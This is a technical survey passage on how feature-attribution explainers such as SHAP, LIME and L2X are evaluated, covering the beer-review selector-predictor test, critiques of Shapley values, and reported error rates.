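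The other answer is a minimal sufficient subset, a set of features that alone gives the same prediction and from which none can be dropped without changing it. Here the subset is {very, good}, which leaves out "nice". "Very" and "good" together give 0.9 without any other word, and every combination that reaches 0.9 contains both.

The two explanations often agree. For "The movie was good", both pick out only "good". They differ when the input contains another feature that the model would have used if the deciding one had been absent. For example, in Lundberg and Lee's survey, three people are paid according to the highest score among them. The Shapley values credit them with 3, 2 and 0, but the top scorer alone is sufficient for the full payment of 5.

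### Average influence and actual use

Camburu distinguishes neighbourhood explanations from pointwise explanations. A neighbourhood explanation describes how much each feature influences the output on average over many masked versions of the input. A pointwise explanation names the features that the model used on the original input. Shapley values suit neighbourhood explanations because a fair division of a team's winnings takes into account what each player could have achieved in any smaller team.

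SHAP is designed to give neighbourhood explanations. Camburu counts L2X among the methods designed to find minimal sufficient subsets, although it does this imperfectly because it selects a fixed number of features, K. With K = 1, L2X cannot return both "very" and "good", and with K = 3 it has to add an unnecessary word. INVASE, a related method, lets the number of features vary between inputs.

LIME is harder to classify, and Camburu deliberately leaves open whether every additive explainer should aim for Shapley values. In the example, LIME's explanation depends on σ, the width of its distance weighting. If all eight masks count equally, the regression gives "good" 0.425, "nice" 0.375 and "very" 0.125, almost the same as the Shapley values. If σ is so small that practically only the full review and the versions with one word missing count, the coefficients are 0.2 for "good", 0.2 for "very"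 and 0 for "nice", which is the pointwise explanation. Changing σ may therefore change which explanation LIME estimates, as well as how accurate the estimate is.

### Where each kind of explanation misleads

Shapley values do not reveal whether a feature is redundant. "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7 under the four rules, with Shapley values of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A second model that adds 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" gives the same score and the same Shapley values, but it reaches 0.7 only with both words, while the first model reaches it with "nice" alone. The two models can be distinguished by their minimal sufficient subsets, which are {nice} for the first and {nice, good} for the second.

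Minimal sufficient subsets do badly when features cancel each other. Camburu illustrates this with a rule-based model for beer reviews. The model recognizes three aspects (taste, smell and appearance) and six opinion words with fixed scores, such as 1 for "amazing", 0.6 for "good" and −0.6 for "bad". Each opinion word counts toward the nearest aspect mentioned. The model adds up the aspects' scores and limits the total to between −1 and 1.

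The review "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" scores 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. "Amazing appearance" alone also scores 1, so a minimal sufficient subset can leave out the smell and the taste, even though the model used both. A brewer would probably want to know about the bad taste. The Shapley values include all six words, but they don't show that the good smell and the bad taste cancel exactly. They also give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats the two aspects alike.

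An input can also have several minimal sufficient subsets. Suppose the model reports only the score for taste and uses the strongest word when several positive words refer to taste. "Tastes good, refreshing" then scores 0.6, since "good" and "refreshing" are each worth 0.6. Both {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing} are sufficient. L2X and INVASE return only one set, so the user doesn't learn about the other. SIS looks for several sufficient subsets but requires them not to overlap, so it would find only one of these, because both contain "Tastes". The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each of the other two words. They correctly treat those two words as equals but don't show that either one is sufficient together with "Tastes".

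Both kinds of explanation depend on masking, and masking can make the model do something it didn't do on the original text. Take "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" and a model that reports only the score for smell. "Peculiar" is worth −0.3, so the output is −0.3. The taste is irrelevant to how the model got there. But when "Tastes" is masked, the nearest remaining aspect to "horrible" is "smell", and the output drops to −1. The Shapley values pick up this side effect:

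| Word | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| smell | −0.29 |
| Tastes | 0.26 |
| horrible | −0.14 |
| peculiar | −0.13 |

"Tastes" gets twice the weight of "peculiar", the only opinion word that the model used. The minimal sufficient subset is {peculiar, smell}, which is what one would hope for. If the reviewer had written "Tastes amazing" instead, the output would still be −0.3 and the subset would be the same, but the Shapley value of "Tastes" would fall from 0.26 to −0.33. (Camburu prints 0.02 for it. That value would follow if the model scored the review without "Tastes" at −0.7, whereas the rules give 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.)

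Masking can also mislead in the opposite direction. "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." scores 1 for taste because of the first "amazing". If we mask "smell" and the first "amazing", the second "amazing" attaches to "Tastes" and the score is again 1. So "Tastes" with the second "amazing" is a minimal sufficient subset, although the second "amazing" describes the smell in the full text. The Shapley values are more sensible here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

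### What a test has to specify

Suppose a tester knows the four rules for film reviews and uses them to score explainers. If the answer key is {very, good}, an explainer that computes the Shapley values perfectly fails, because it ranks "nice" above "very". If the answer key is the Shapley ranking, an explainer that returns exactly the words the model used fails, because it omits "nice", the second most important word. In both cases the tester would record an error even though the explainer gave the correct explanation of the kind it was designed to produce. Testers therefore have to state which kind of explanation they are scoring, and the error rates apply only to that kind.

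Published comparisons often didn't distinguish between the two kinds of explanation. Camburu points out that the papers on L2X and INVASE both compared L2X with Shapley methods on artificial data as though the methods were all meant to find the same features. Camburu adds that the two kinds of explanation happen to agree on these datasets.

Which features are sufficient for a prediction depends on what counts as the same prediction. In the orange-skin task, a single large value can place an example outside the sphere, so one feature may be sufficient for the same class, while all four relevant features are needed for the same probability. In the film example, if a tester treated 0.7 and 0.9 as the same score, "nice" alone would be a minimal sufficient subset. Camburu rules this out by treating any difference of 0.1 or more as significant. A trained network's output hardly ever stays exactly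 the same when a word is masked, so a test on networks also needs a stated tolerance.

The beer-review test in the next section applies the pointwise standard, scoring explainers on whether they identify what the network used on each review. A SHAP explanation can fail this test because Shapley values measure something else, or because KernelSHAP estimated them badly.

### The case against exact Shapley values

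The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his collaborators reject the idea that the two kinds of explanation are equally good. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva (2023) argued that Shapley values can assign more importance to features that are irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones. His objection applies to exact Shapley values, so estimating them more accurately would not resolve it.

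A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. If each word can only be present or masked, {very, good} is the only abductive explanation in the film example. "Nice" is therefore irrelevant, although its Shapley value is three times that of "very".

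This notion of sufficiency is stricter than Camburu's, which only requires the prediction to stay the same when all the other features are masked. In the beer review, "amazing appearance" does not guarantee a score of 1, because restoring "bad taste" without "good smell" lowers the score to 0.4. The only set that guarantees it consists of "amazing", "appearance", "good" and "smell". This set is a third defensible answer for that review, and it includes "good smell", one of the two cancelling phrases that the minimal sufficient subset leaves out.

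Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, use an even smaller model, with two features that can each be 0 or 1. One version of it is

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), with output 1. As long as $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 regardless of $x_2$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. For the Shapley values, take the average output over all inputs that agree with (1, 1) on the known features. This average is 0.5 if neither feature is known, 1 if only $x_1$ is known, 1.5 if only $x_2$ is known, and 1 if both are. Then

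$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1.5)=0 \qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.5$$

Although $x_1$ guarantees the output, its score is 0 because it raises the average by 0.5 in one order and lowers it by 0.5 in the other. The irrelevant feature, $x_2$, gets all the credit. More generally, if the first two outputs are $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$, the score of $x_1$ is always 0 and that of $x_2$ is $\alpha$, which can be any number. Replacing unknown features with a fixed baseline doesn't help in this version, since the baseline (0, 0) gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 2.

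*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) counts how often an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one across all 65,536 functions that take four yes-or-no features and return 0 or 1. This happens for at least one input in 61.7% of the functions. But each function has 16 inputs, and the problem occurs in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature ranks first in 1,664 combinations, about 0.16%. These figures treat every function as equally likely, whereas training favors some functions over others, so they do not give the rate for trained networks. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading rankings exist for any number of features, and leaves their distribution among functions to future research. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports initial experiments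 that also found them in publicly available classifiers.

### Objections to the criticism

The criticism assumes that if Shapley values measure importance correctly, they should be closely tied to the features that a sound selection method would choose. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) states this premise explicitly, but someone who wants a neighbourhood explanation has no reason to accept it. "Nice" raises the score in many masked versions of the film review, and its Shapley value of 0.367 accurately reflects that. In the two-feature model, learning that $x_2$ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.5.

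Marques-Silva answers that irrelevant features are "absolutely unimportant", because changing them can't change the prediction once the relevant ones are fixed. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* warns that the scores can persuade people to look at the wrong causes of predictions. This is a good argument against the common reading of SHAP's output as a ranking of what led to a particular prediction, but it doesn't show that the Shapley value is wrong as a measure of average influence. The disagreement is about whether a user needs to know what led to the prediction or how much influence each feature has on average, and Camburu would leave that choice to the user.

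Another objection is that the examples are artificial. Some are decision trees whose classes are numbers such as 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the Shapley values average these numbers as if they were quantities. In one pair of trees, changing two outputs from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3 moves the only relevant feature from last to first in the ranking, although neither output applies to the input being explained. With a real classifier, one would normally explain the probability of a class, and averaging class numbers would make little sense. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and reply with a model whose output is a continuous quantity. It has the same four averages as the table above, so the scores are again 0 and 0.5.

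### Corrected scores

Marques-Silva and colleagues do not want to abandon Shapley values. They blame the function that says what a set of features is worth. SHAP uses the expected output, and they replace it with

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A feature now gets credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set of features into a sufficient one. An irrelevant feature never does that, so its score is always 0. In the two-feature model, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. In the film example, "very" and "good" get 0.5 each and "nice" gets 0. The corrected score is thus a pointwise explanation based on Shapley values.

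A milder correction keeps the averaging but replaces the model's output with 1 if the model predicts the same class as for the original input and 0 if it doesn't. According to Marques-Silva, this removes the problems for classifiers with more than two classes but not for those that return 0 or 1. With only two classes, the new output is either the old output or 1 minus the old output, so the correction can change only the signs of the scores.

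The corrected scores still have some of the difficulties described above. For "Tastes good, refreshing", they are 2/3 for "Tastes" and 1/6 each for "good" and "refreshing", which again doesn't show that either of those two words would do. Masking can also affect the corrected scores. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", "Tastes" is relevant by the logical definition, because without it "horrible" would attach to "smell".

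Checking whether a set of features is sufficient means ruling out every input that has the same values for those features but gets a different prediction. This takes far too long for a large network, and the estimate needs many such checks. The group's program, nuSHAP, therefore checks only a sample of inputs and counts a set as sufficient if no input in the sample contradicts it. Marques-Silva and colleagues concede that the resulting explanations are accurate for the sample but may not fully match the model.

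They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using the same samples for both. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top five features. The average was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data, 0.41 for a nearest-neighbor model that detects spam, and 0.0 for a convolutional network on handwritten digits, where the highest score among 20 images was 0.06. Marques-Silva concludes that SHAP's results are of very poor quality.

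The comparison doesn't show which ranking was closer to what the network used, because the two programs are designed to measure different things and there is no independent record of what the network used. nuSHAP's own check is also weakest on the digits. Each image has 784 pixels, and the samples contained about 2,930 inputs on average, so a set of pixels may count as sufficient merely because no input in the sample contradicts it. Marques-Silva himself calls nuSHAP a prototype.

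*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) mentions that Biradar and colleagues replaced Shapley values with other measures of voting power from political theory. Marques-Silva and colleagues object that these measures can also give unsatisfactory results. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still describes the use of Shapley values as a prime example of a provable lack of rigor.

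## Getting ground truth from a network that selects its own inputs

Camburu and colleagues obtained ground truth from a trained network by Lei and colleagues that first selects some of the tokens in a beer review and then computes the score from those tokens alone. If the other tokens have no effect on the score, an explainer makes an error when it ranks one of them above a token the network relied on, and nobody has to judge whether the explanation looks sensible. But the other tokens can influence which tokens the network selects, so it is hard to establish that they have no effect.

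### A selector and a predictor

The selector-predictor network consists of two neural networks in sequence. The selector reads the whole review in both directions and gives each token a probability of being selected. The predictor receives only the selected tokens and outputs the score. (Lei and colleagues call the two parts the generator and the encoder.) For a review $x$, the complete network $m$ therefore computes

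$$m(x) = \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{sel}(x))$$

The training data contain reviews and star ratings, but no information about which words are the right ones to select. Write $y$ for the rating, $S$ for the selected tokens, and $z_t$ for a number that is 1 if token $t$ is selected and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes the expected value of

$$\bigl(\mathrm{pred}(S)-y\bigr)^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

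The first term is the squared error of the score. The second penalizes every selected token, and the third penalizes each start or stop of the selection, which favors phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and $\lambda_2$ to twice that. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, the penalty is 0.0033 for seven consecutive words from the middle of a review and 0.0105 for seven isolated words. These penalties are substantial compared with the mean squared error of a network that read the full reviews, which was 0.0087.

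Selecting a token is all or nothing, which creates the same obstacle for gradients as in L2X. Lei and colleagues get around it by sampling. They draw a few selections at random according to the selector's probabilities, compute the cost of each, and use the identity

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{cost}\cdot\frac{\partial \log p(z\mid x)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

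where $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters and $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability of the selection $z$. The average over the sampled selections estimates the right-hand side. Training thus makes cheap selections more likely and expensive ones less likely. After training, the network selects every token with a probability of at least 0.5.

Lei and colleagues trained a separate network for each aspect. To reduce the correlation between the ratings of different aspects, they trained each network on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews chosen so that the other ratings predict the rating for that aspect poorly. They then looked at about 1,000 reviews in which people had labeled each sentence with the aspects it covers. In one version of the network, 96.3% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate (how the beer feels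 in the mouth). These results measure plausibility, so they show that the selected words are about the right subject, but not that the unselected words had no influence.

### How unselected tokens can still matter

Camburu and colleagues describe a network that might have learned the following rules, where the first one that applies determines the result:

| The review contains | Selected token | Score |
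|---|---|---|
| "very good" | very | 1 |
| "not good" | not | 0.1 |
| "good" | good | 0.8 |
| none of these | nothing | 0.5 |

For "The movie is not good", the selector passes only "not" to the predictor, which returns 0.1. The selector picks "not" only when "good" follows, so "good" affects the score even though the predictor never receives it. Without "good", the selector would pick nothing and the score would be 0.5. Camburu and colleagues call this hidden use of unselected tokens a handshake. A tester who treated every unselected token as irrelevant would wrongly penalize an explainer for naming "good" as important.

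The training objective doesn't discourage this. It rewards accurate scores and short, connected selections, and "not" is one token shorter than "not good".

In a more extreme handshake, the selector's choice of token encodes the class. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that picks the first word of a text if the text belongs to one class and the last word if it belongs to the other. The predictor then only has to check which position the word came from. The selection is as short as possible and sufficient for a perfect prediction, but it explains nothing. In a similar example from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), the selector picks a comma for one class and a period for the other. Both papers call this failure degeneration.

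Something similar has happened in practice. According to *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023), researchers in 2019 gave a selector the class that another network had predicted from the full text. The selector and the predictor learned a code that included a period for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. Supplying the class made the code easier to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often a selector would learn one without being given the class.

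### Which reviews the test keeps

Camburu and colleagues trained three of these networks, for appearance, aroma and palate, with the original code and its default settings. They then discarded the reviews for which they couldn't trust the selection.

In the first check, Camburu and colleagues take the tokens $S$ that the selector picked from a review and feed them back into the network as a complete review. They keep the original review only if the selector picks all of $S$ again. In the example above, the selector picks "not" from "The movie is not good". Given "not" alone, it picks nothing, so they discard the review.

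The second check is whether at least one selected token is clearly relevant. Camburu and colleagues remove one token at a time from the selection, run the predictor on the rest, and record how much the score changes. They count a token as clearly relevant if the score changes by at least 0.1 on the rescaled range, which corresponds to half a star, the smallest step in the website's ratings. If no selected token reaches this threshold, they discard the review.

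The relevance of the other selected tokens is uncertain. Some may be filler, such as a "the" that the selector picked only to keep a phrase connected. Others may be essential in combination, even though removing any one of them changes little. The test therefore doesn't check how an explainer ranks the selected tokens against each other. It checks only that the top-ranked token is a selected one and that every clearly relevant token ranks above every unselected one.

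The table shows what the two checks removed and what the remaining reviews look like. The shares left are calculated from the two losses.

| | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost because the selector chose differently the second time | 15.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% |
| Lost from the remainder because no token was clearly relevant | 73.2% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Share of the original reviews left | 23% | 12% | 20% |
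| Reviews left | 20,508 | 7,621 | 16,494 |
| Average tokens per review | 145 | 139 | 153 |
| Average selected tokens | 16.9 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Average clearly relevant tokens | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Average unselected tokens | 121 | 123 | 137 |

The figures for aroma seem to contain a mistake. The losses imply that the original collections contained about 91,000, 65,000 and 81,000 reviews. But Camburu writes that the training set for appearance was 10,000 reviews larger than the other two, which would put aroma at about 81,000 as well. In that case, only about 9% of the aroma reviews were kept.

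The remaining 44,623 reviews are enough for a precise error rate, but they are not a representative sample. The first check favors reviews in which the selected phrase stands on its own and discards those in which the selector's choice depends on the surrounding text. The second favors reviews in which a single word has a large effect and discards those with sentiment spread over several words. One decisive word is probably easier for an explainer to identify than a combination of words, so the test may well underestimate how often explainers fail on the discarded reviews. Nobody can check this directly, because those reviews have no ground truth.

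However, the second check makes the test harder because it removes a token from the selection after the selector has finished, while LIME and SHAP mask tokens in the review before the selector runs. If they mask "gorgeous", the selector may pick "lovely" from another sentence instead, and the score may hardly change. An explainer that relies on masking would then have difficulty detecting that the network used "gorgeous" on the original review.

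### What the first check proves

Camburu and colleagues claim that the unselected tokens in the remaining reviews have "zero contribution" to the prediction. To prove this, they argue that if an unselected token takes part in a handshake, removing it must change the prediction. They conclude that if removing all the unselected tokens together leaves the prediction unchanged, the review contains no handshake.

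This conclusion doesn't follow, because the effects of several tokens can cancel when all of them are removed together. Take a selector that picks the token $a$ unless exactly one of $b$ and $c$ is present, and a predictor that returns 0.9 for $a$ and 0.5 for an empty selection:

| Input | Selected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a b c | a | 0.9 |
| a b | nothing | 0.5 |
| a c | nothing | 0.5 |
| a | a | 0.9 |

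The selector picks $a$ from the input abc. It picks $a$ again when given $a$ alone, so the input passes the first check. Removing $a$ from the selection lowers the score by 0.4, so $a$ is relevant and the input also passes the second check. The test would then treat $b$ and $c$ as irrelevant. But removing either $b$ or $c$ alone changes the selection and lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5, so both tokens take part in a handshake by the proof's own criterion.

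Double negation has much the same structure. A network might select only "good" from "I can't say it isn't good" and give it a high score. Removing "can't" makes the sentence negative, but removing both negations makes "good" positive again.

The test can penalize an explainer for a reasonable answer on such an input. If LIME's distance weighting is so narrow that its regression uses only the full input and the versions with one token missing, $a$, $b$ and $c$ each get a weight of 0.4. These weights accurately describe what happens when any one of the three is missing. But LIME has to put the three tokens in some order, and if $b$ or $c$ comes before $a$, the test counts an error.

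In the 2020 thesis, Camburu makes a weaker claim, which is correct. If the selector picks the same tokens $S$ the second time, the predictor receives the same input as before, so

$$m(S)=\mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{sel}(S))=\mathrm{pred}(S)=m(x)$$

The selected tokens alone therefore give the same score as the complete review, so they are a sufficient subset. The thesis then explicitly assumes that tokens outside this subset are irrelevant, but warns that they may include groups that cancel each other out.

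Sufficiency gives little information about the unselected tokens. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the usual measure of it as $s(x)-s(x^R)$, where $s$ is the model's score for the class it originally predicted and $x^R$ is the input reduced to the selected tokens. The measure uses the model's output on only the full and reduced inputs. In the example, these are abc and $a$, so the measure doesn't reflect the drop in the score for ac.

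Even the punctuation code could pass both checks. Suppose the selector picks a period from a positive review, and the predictor gives a period a high score. When the selector runs on the period alone, it has no comma to choose, so it may well pick the period again. The period would then be sufficient and clearly relevant. The selector used other words to classify the review as positive, but the test would treat all of them as irrelevant.

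The three beer networks probably didn't learn anything so extreme. Lei and colleagues' networks mostly selected words about the right aspect, and in the palate review that Camburu gives as an example, the only selected token is "gorgeous". This evidence doesn't rule out subtler cases, in which an unselected word influences which sensible phrase the selector picks. How often these occur in the 44,623 reviews is unknown.

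### Other limits and proposed repairs

Camburu describes the result as a sanity check rather than a complete evaluation. Failing it reveals a problem with an explainer, at least by the pointwise standard, but an explainer can pass and still be unfaithful because the correct order of all the tokens is unknown. The remaining reviews are also specific to one trained network. Training the same architecture again from different starting values could produce different selections and therefore a different test.

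The selection may contain more tokens than the network needs. Checking whether it is minimal might require trying every subset of it, and Camburu leaves open whether there is a faster way. A selection of 17 tokens, about the average for appearance, has 131,072 subsets. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) also notes that finding minimal sufficient subsets takes a lot of computation, and lists research that avoids this by working with simpler models, such as decision trees, linear models and small neural networks. Camburu instead uses the second check, which prevents the test from penalizing an explainer for ranking a superfluous selected token below an equally superfluous unselected one, though it doesn't establish that the selection is minimal.

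A review can also contain a second sufficient subset that the selector ignored. An explainer that finds it loses points, even though its answer is as good as the network's own selection. Camburu says it is unclear how often this happens, but she thinks cancelling tokens probably rarely cause the test to penalize an explainer wrongly. For that to happen, the selector would have to skip tokens that actually cancel each other out and select others that appear to matter only because of a side effect of masking.

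The thesis proposes several repairs and leaves them for future work:

- Run the network on the unselected tokens alone. If the score equals that of the full review, they contain another sufficient subset. If it merely differs from the score for an empty baseline, they contain something the network would have used in the absence of the selected tokens. Discarding reviews of this second kind would bring the test closer to one that is also fair to neighbourhood explanations such as SHAP's. The check misses cases in which the ignored words need a selected one to have any effect. In "The beer tastes nice, very good", for example, "nice" may count only if "tastes" is present.
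- Remove each unselected token from the review, one at a time, and discard the review if the score changes. This would catch the abc example. It would miss a case in which "amazing" and "awesome" cancel "horrible" and "awful", because removing any one of the four leaves the cancellation intact.
- Compare scores instead of selections in the first check, with some tolerance. Camburu noticed that the two scores were often very close even when the selector had picked different tokens the second time. The first check may therefore have discarded many reviews for trivial reasons, such as a dropped "the".

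Removing each unselected token on its own would have taken about 5.7 million runs of the network, one for each unselected token in the remaining reviews. That is little more than 1% of the roughly 446 million runs Camburu used for LIME, with 10,000 masked versions of each review. The test could then have excluded every review in which removing a single unselected token changes the score. This would not prove that the unselected tokens contribute nothing, but it would remove the most direct counterexamples.

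### Can training prevent handshakes?

Camburu ends the discussion of selector-predictor networks by asking whether training could force the selection to be sufficient. Since 2019, other researchers have worked on preventing degeneration, though mostly to get selections that make sense to people.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* traces the problem to having no control over the words left out. It adds a requirement called comprehensiveness, which means that the selection should leave no relevant information in the remaining text. The first-word/last-word code violates this because almost all the evidence for the class stays outside the selection. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* adds a competitor to the selector. The selector picks words that support the true class, while the competitor tries to pick similar-looking words from texts of the other class.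 Every text contains commas and periods, so the competitor could easily imitate a punctuation code, and the code would no longer help the selector.

*FR* (2022) has the selector and the predictor share the part that turns words into vectors. It claims that this network doesn't degenerate as long as it predicts accurately. It also criticizes earlier remedies that add penalties to the predictor, because researchers have to tune the penalties by comparing the selections with words that people have marked, which are expensive to collect. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) credits *FR* with the strongest improvement among methods that give an additional module access to the full text. It also lists other attempted remedies, including different learning rates for the selector and the predictor and random noise in the selected text. Even so, its subtitle refers to spurious correlations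 "in even clean datasets".

*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* explains why the problem keeps returning. At each training step, the selector picks whatever gives the current predictor the lowest expected error. If the predictor has a slight bias toward a meaningless token, the selector can exploit it, and further training can reinforce this. Maximizing the mutual information between the selection and the class doesn't prevent the selector and predictor from sharing a code, and the same kind of signalling can occur in an explainer such as L2X. *Hide&Seek* (2026) reported a proof that a natural-looking loss function from earlier work on explanations can cause unintended information leakage.

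A selection can also look sensible while hiding the reason for the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a selector that classifies a text as negative because it mentions Iran, then passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor also classifies the text as negative, and the reader sees an ordinary negative word. If the selector picks "disappointed" only when "Iran" is present, Camburu's first check discards the text. If it also picks "disappointed" when no other word is available, the text stays in the test, which then penalizes an explainer that correctly points to "Iran".

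A plausible-looking selection is therefore not enough for testing explainers. A network that bases its score on a comma would be a good target model, as long as the selector's choice of the comma didn't depend on the rest of the review. Making the selector pick opinion words instead of commas improves the selections for human readers but doesn't guarantee that the other words had no effect on the score.

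The idea of running a network on its own selection has since reappeared in research on graphs, which consist of nodes connected by edges. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 for its importance and make a prediction from the weighted graph. When a network processes its own weighted graph, it often assigns different weights, and this has occurred in all the main designs. On a benchmark where the edges that should matter are known, the weights that changed were mostly those of the other edges. If text networks behave similarly, then for many of the beer reviews that failed the first check, the two selections may have differed only in unimportant tokens. That would fit Camburu's observation that the scores often barely changed.

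Tai and colleagues attribute the changes to how these networks compute an edge's weight, which depends partly on neighboring edges. Once the first pass has weakened some of those neighbors, the weight changes too. They suggest that edges the network treats as important carry a signal of their own and so stay stable. A strong penalty on the size of the selection weakens this stability. In one of their experiments, accuracy was around 95% to 97% with mild penalties but fell to 81% with the strongest one. The weights of the important edges had also become sensitive to their surroundings under that penalty.

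They reduce the weight of any edge that changes between the two passes. With the correction at a strength of 1, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.4 ends up at 0.45, while an edge that stays at 0.7 keeps its weight and now ranks above it. On their benchmarks, this brought the explanations closer to the edges that ought to matter, though the network may not have used those edges. It also added about 4% to 6% more computation. The correction would not reveal the handshake in the abc example, because the selector picks $a$ both times and never picks $b$ or $c$.

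## Error rates of LIME, SHAP and L2X on the beer-review networks

Camburu and colleagues ran LIME, SHAP and L2X on the 44,623 beer reviews that passed both checks and compared each explainer's ranking of the tokens with the network's own selection. SHAP ranked at least one unselected token above a clearly relevant one in about 13% of the reviews, LIME in about 22% and L2X in about 30%. These percentages combine the three networks, whose results differ considerably.

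### Three ways to count errors

An explainer ranks the tokens of a review $x$ as $r_1(x), r_2(x), \dots$, from most to least important. The set $N(x)$ contains the tokens that the network did not select, $C(x)$ contains the clearly relevant tokens, and $G$ contains the reviews in the test.

The first measure is the percentage of reviews in which the explainer's top token is one that the network did not select:

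$$E_1=\frac{100}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\mathbf{1}\bigl[r_1(x)\in N(x)\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Camburu and colleagues consider an explainer's failure most dramatic when it presents a token that supposedly had no effect as the main reason for the prediction.

The second measure is the percentage of reviews in which at least one unselected token ranks above a clearly relevant one:

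$$E_2=\frac{100}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{some } r_i(x)\in N(x) \text{ and } r_j(x)\in C(x) \text{ with } i<j\bigr]$$

The third is the average number of misplaced tokens per review. If $\ell(x)$ is the rank of the clearly relevant token that the explainer places lowest, then

$$E_3=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\;\sum_{i<\ell(x)}\mathbf{1}\bigl[r_i(x)\in N(x)\bigr]$$

In an invented example, a network that scores appearance is given the review "lovely dark foam but the taste is bland" and selects "lovely dark foam". Removing either "lovely" or "foam" from the selection changes the score by more than 0.1. Removing "dark" does not, so its relevance is uncertain.

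Suppose an explainer ranks the tokens in the order "lovely", "taste", "dark", "bland", "foam", "is", "but", "the". The first measure records no error because the top token, "lovely", is a selected one. The second records an error because "taste", an unselected token, ranks above "foam", a clearly relevant one. The third counts two unselected tokens, "taste" and "bland", above "foam", the lowest-ranked clearly relevant token. "Dark" doesn't count as misplaced, wherever it ranks.

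If another explainer's ranking begins with "taste", "lovely", "foam", it makes an error on all three measures, although it misplaces only one token. It does worse than the first explainer on the first measure and better on the third.

Every review has at least one clearly relevant token, so ranking an unselected token first also counts as an error on the second measure. The second measure is therefore never lower than the first. It also depends on the threshold of 0.1, which leaves only one or two clearly relevant tokens in most reviews. With a lower threshold, more tokens would be clearly relevant, so on the same reviews the second and third measures could only rise or stay the same.

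### The results

Camburu reports the following figures. The numbers in parentheses are standard deviations.

| Network | Explainer | Top token unselected | Any unselected token above a clearly relevant one | Misplaced tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | LIME | 4.24% | 24.39% | 7.02 (24.12) |
| Appearance | SHAP | 4.74% | 16.81% | 1.16 (7.75) |
| Appearance | L2X | 6.58% | 28.85% | 3.54 (12.66) |
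| Aroma | LIME | 14.79% | 32.08% | 12.74 (33.54) |
| Aroma | SHAP | 4.24% | 13.53% | 0.83 (7.10) |
| Aroma | L2X | 12.95% | 31.61% | 4.41 (16.25) |
| Palate | LIME | 2.92% | 13.93% | 3.48 (17.38) |
| Palate | SHAP | 2.65% | 9.20% | 9.25 (9.70) |
| Palate | L2X | 12.77% | 29.83% | 3.70 (13.05) |

The highest error rate on the first measure is LIME's on the aroma network, where it ranks an unselected token first in about one review in seven. The lowest is SHAP's on the palate network, at about one in 38.

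These percentages are far below what random ordering would produce. Based on the average counts, an explainer that ordered tokens at random would put an unselected token first about 88% of the time for appearance, 92% for aroma and 94% for palate. (The printed counts don't quite add up. For appearance, 16.9 selected and 121 unselected tokens make 138, but the average review is listed as having 145. Either total gives the same rounded percentages.) With one clearly relevant token among about 120 unselected ones, a random order would also contain an error on the second measure about 99% of the time, and would misplace about 60 tokens on average.

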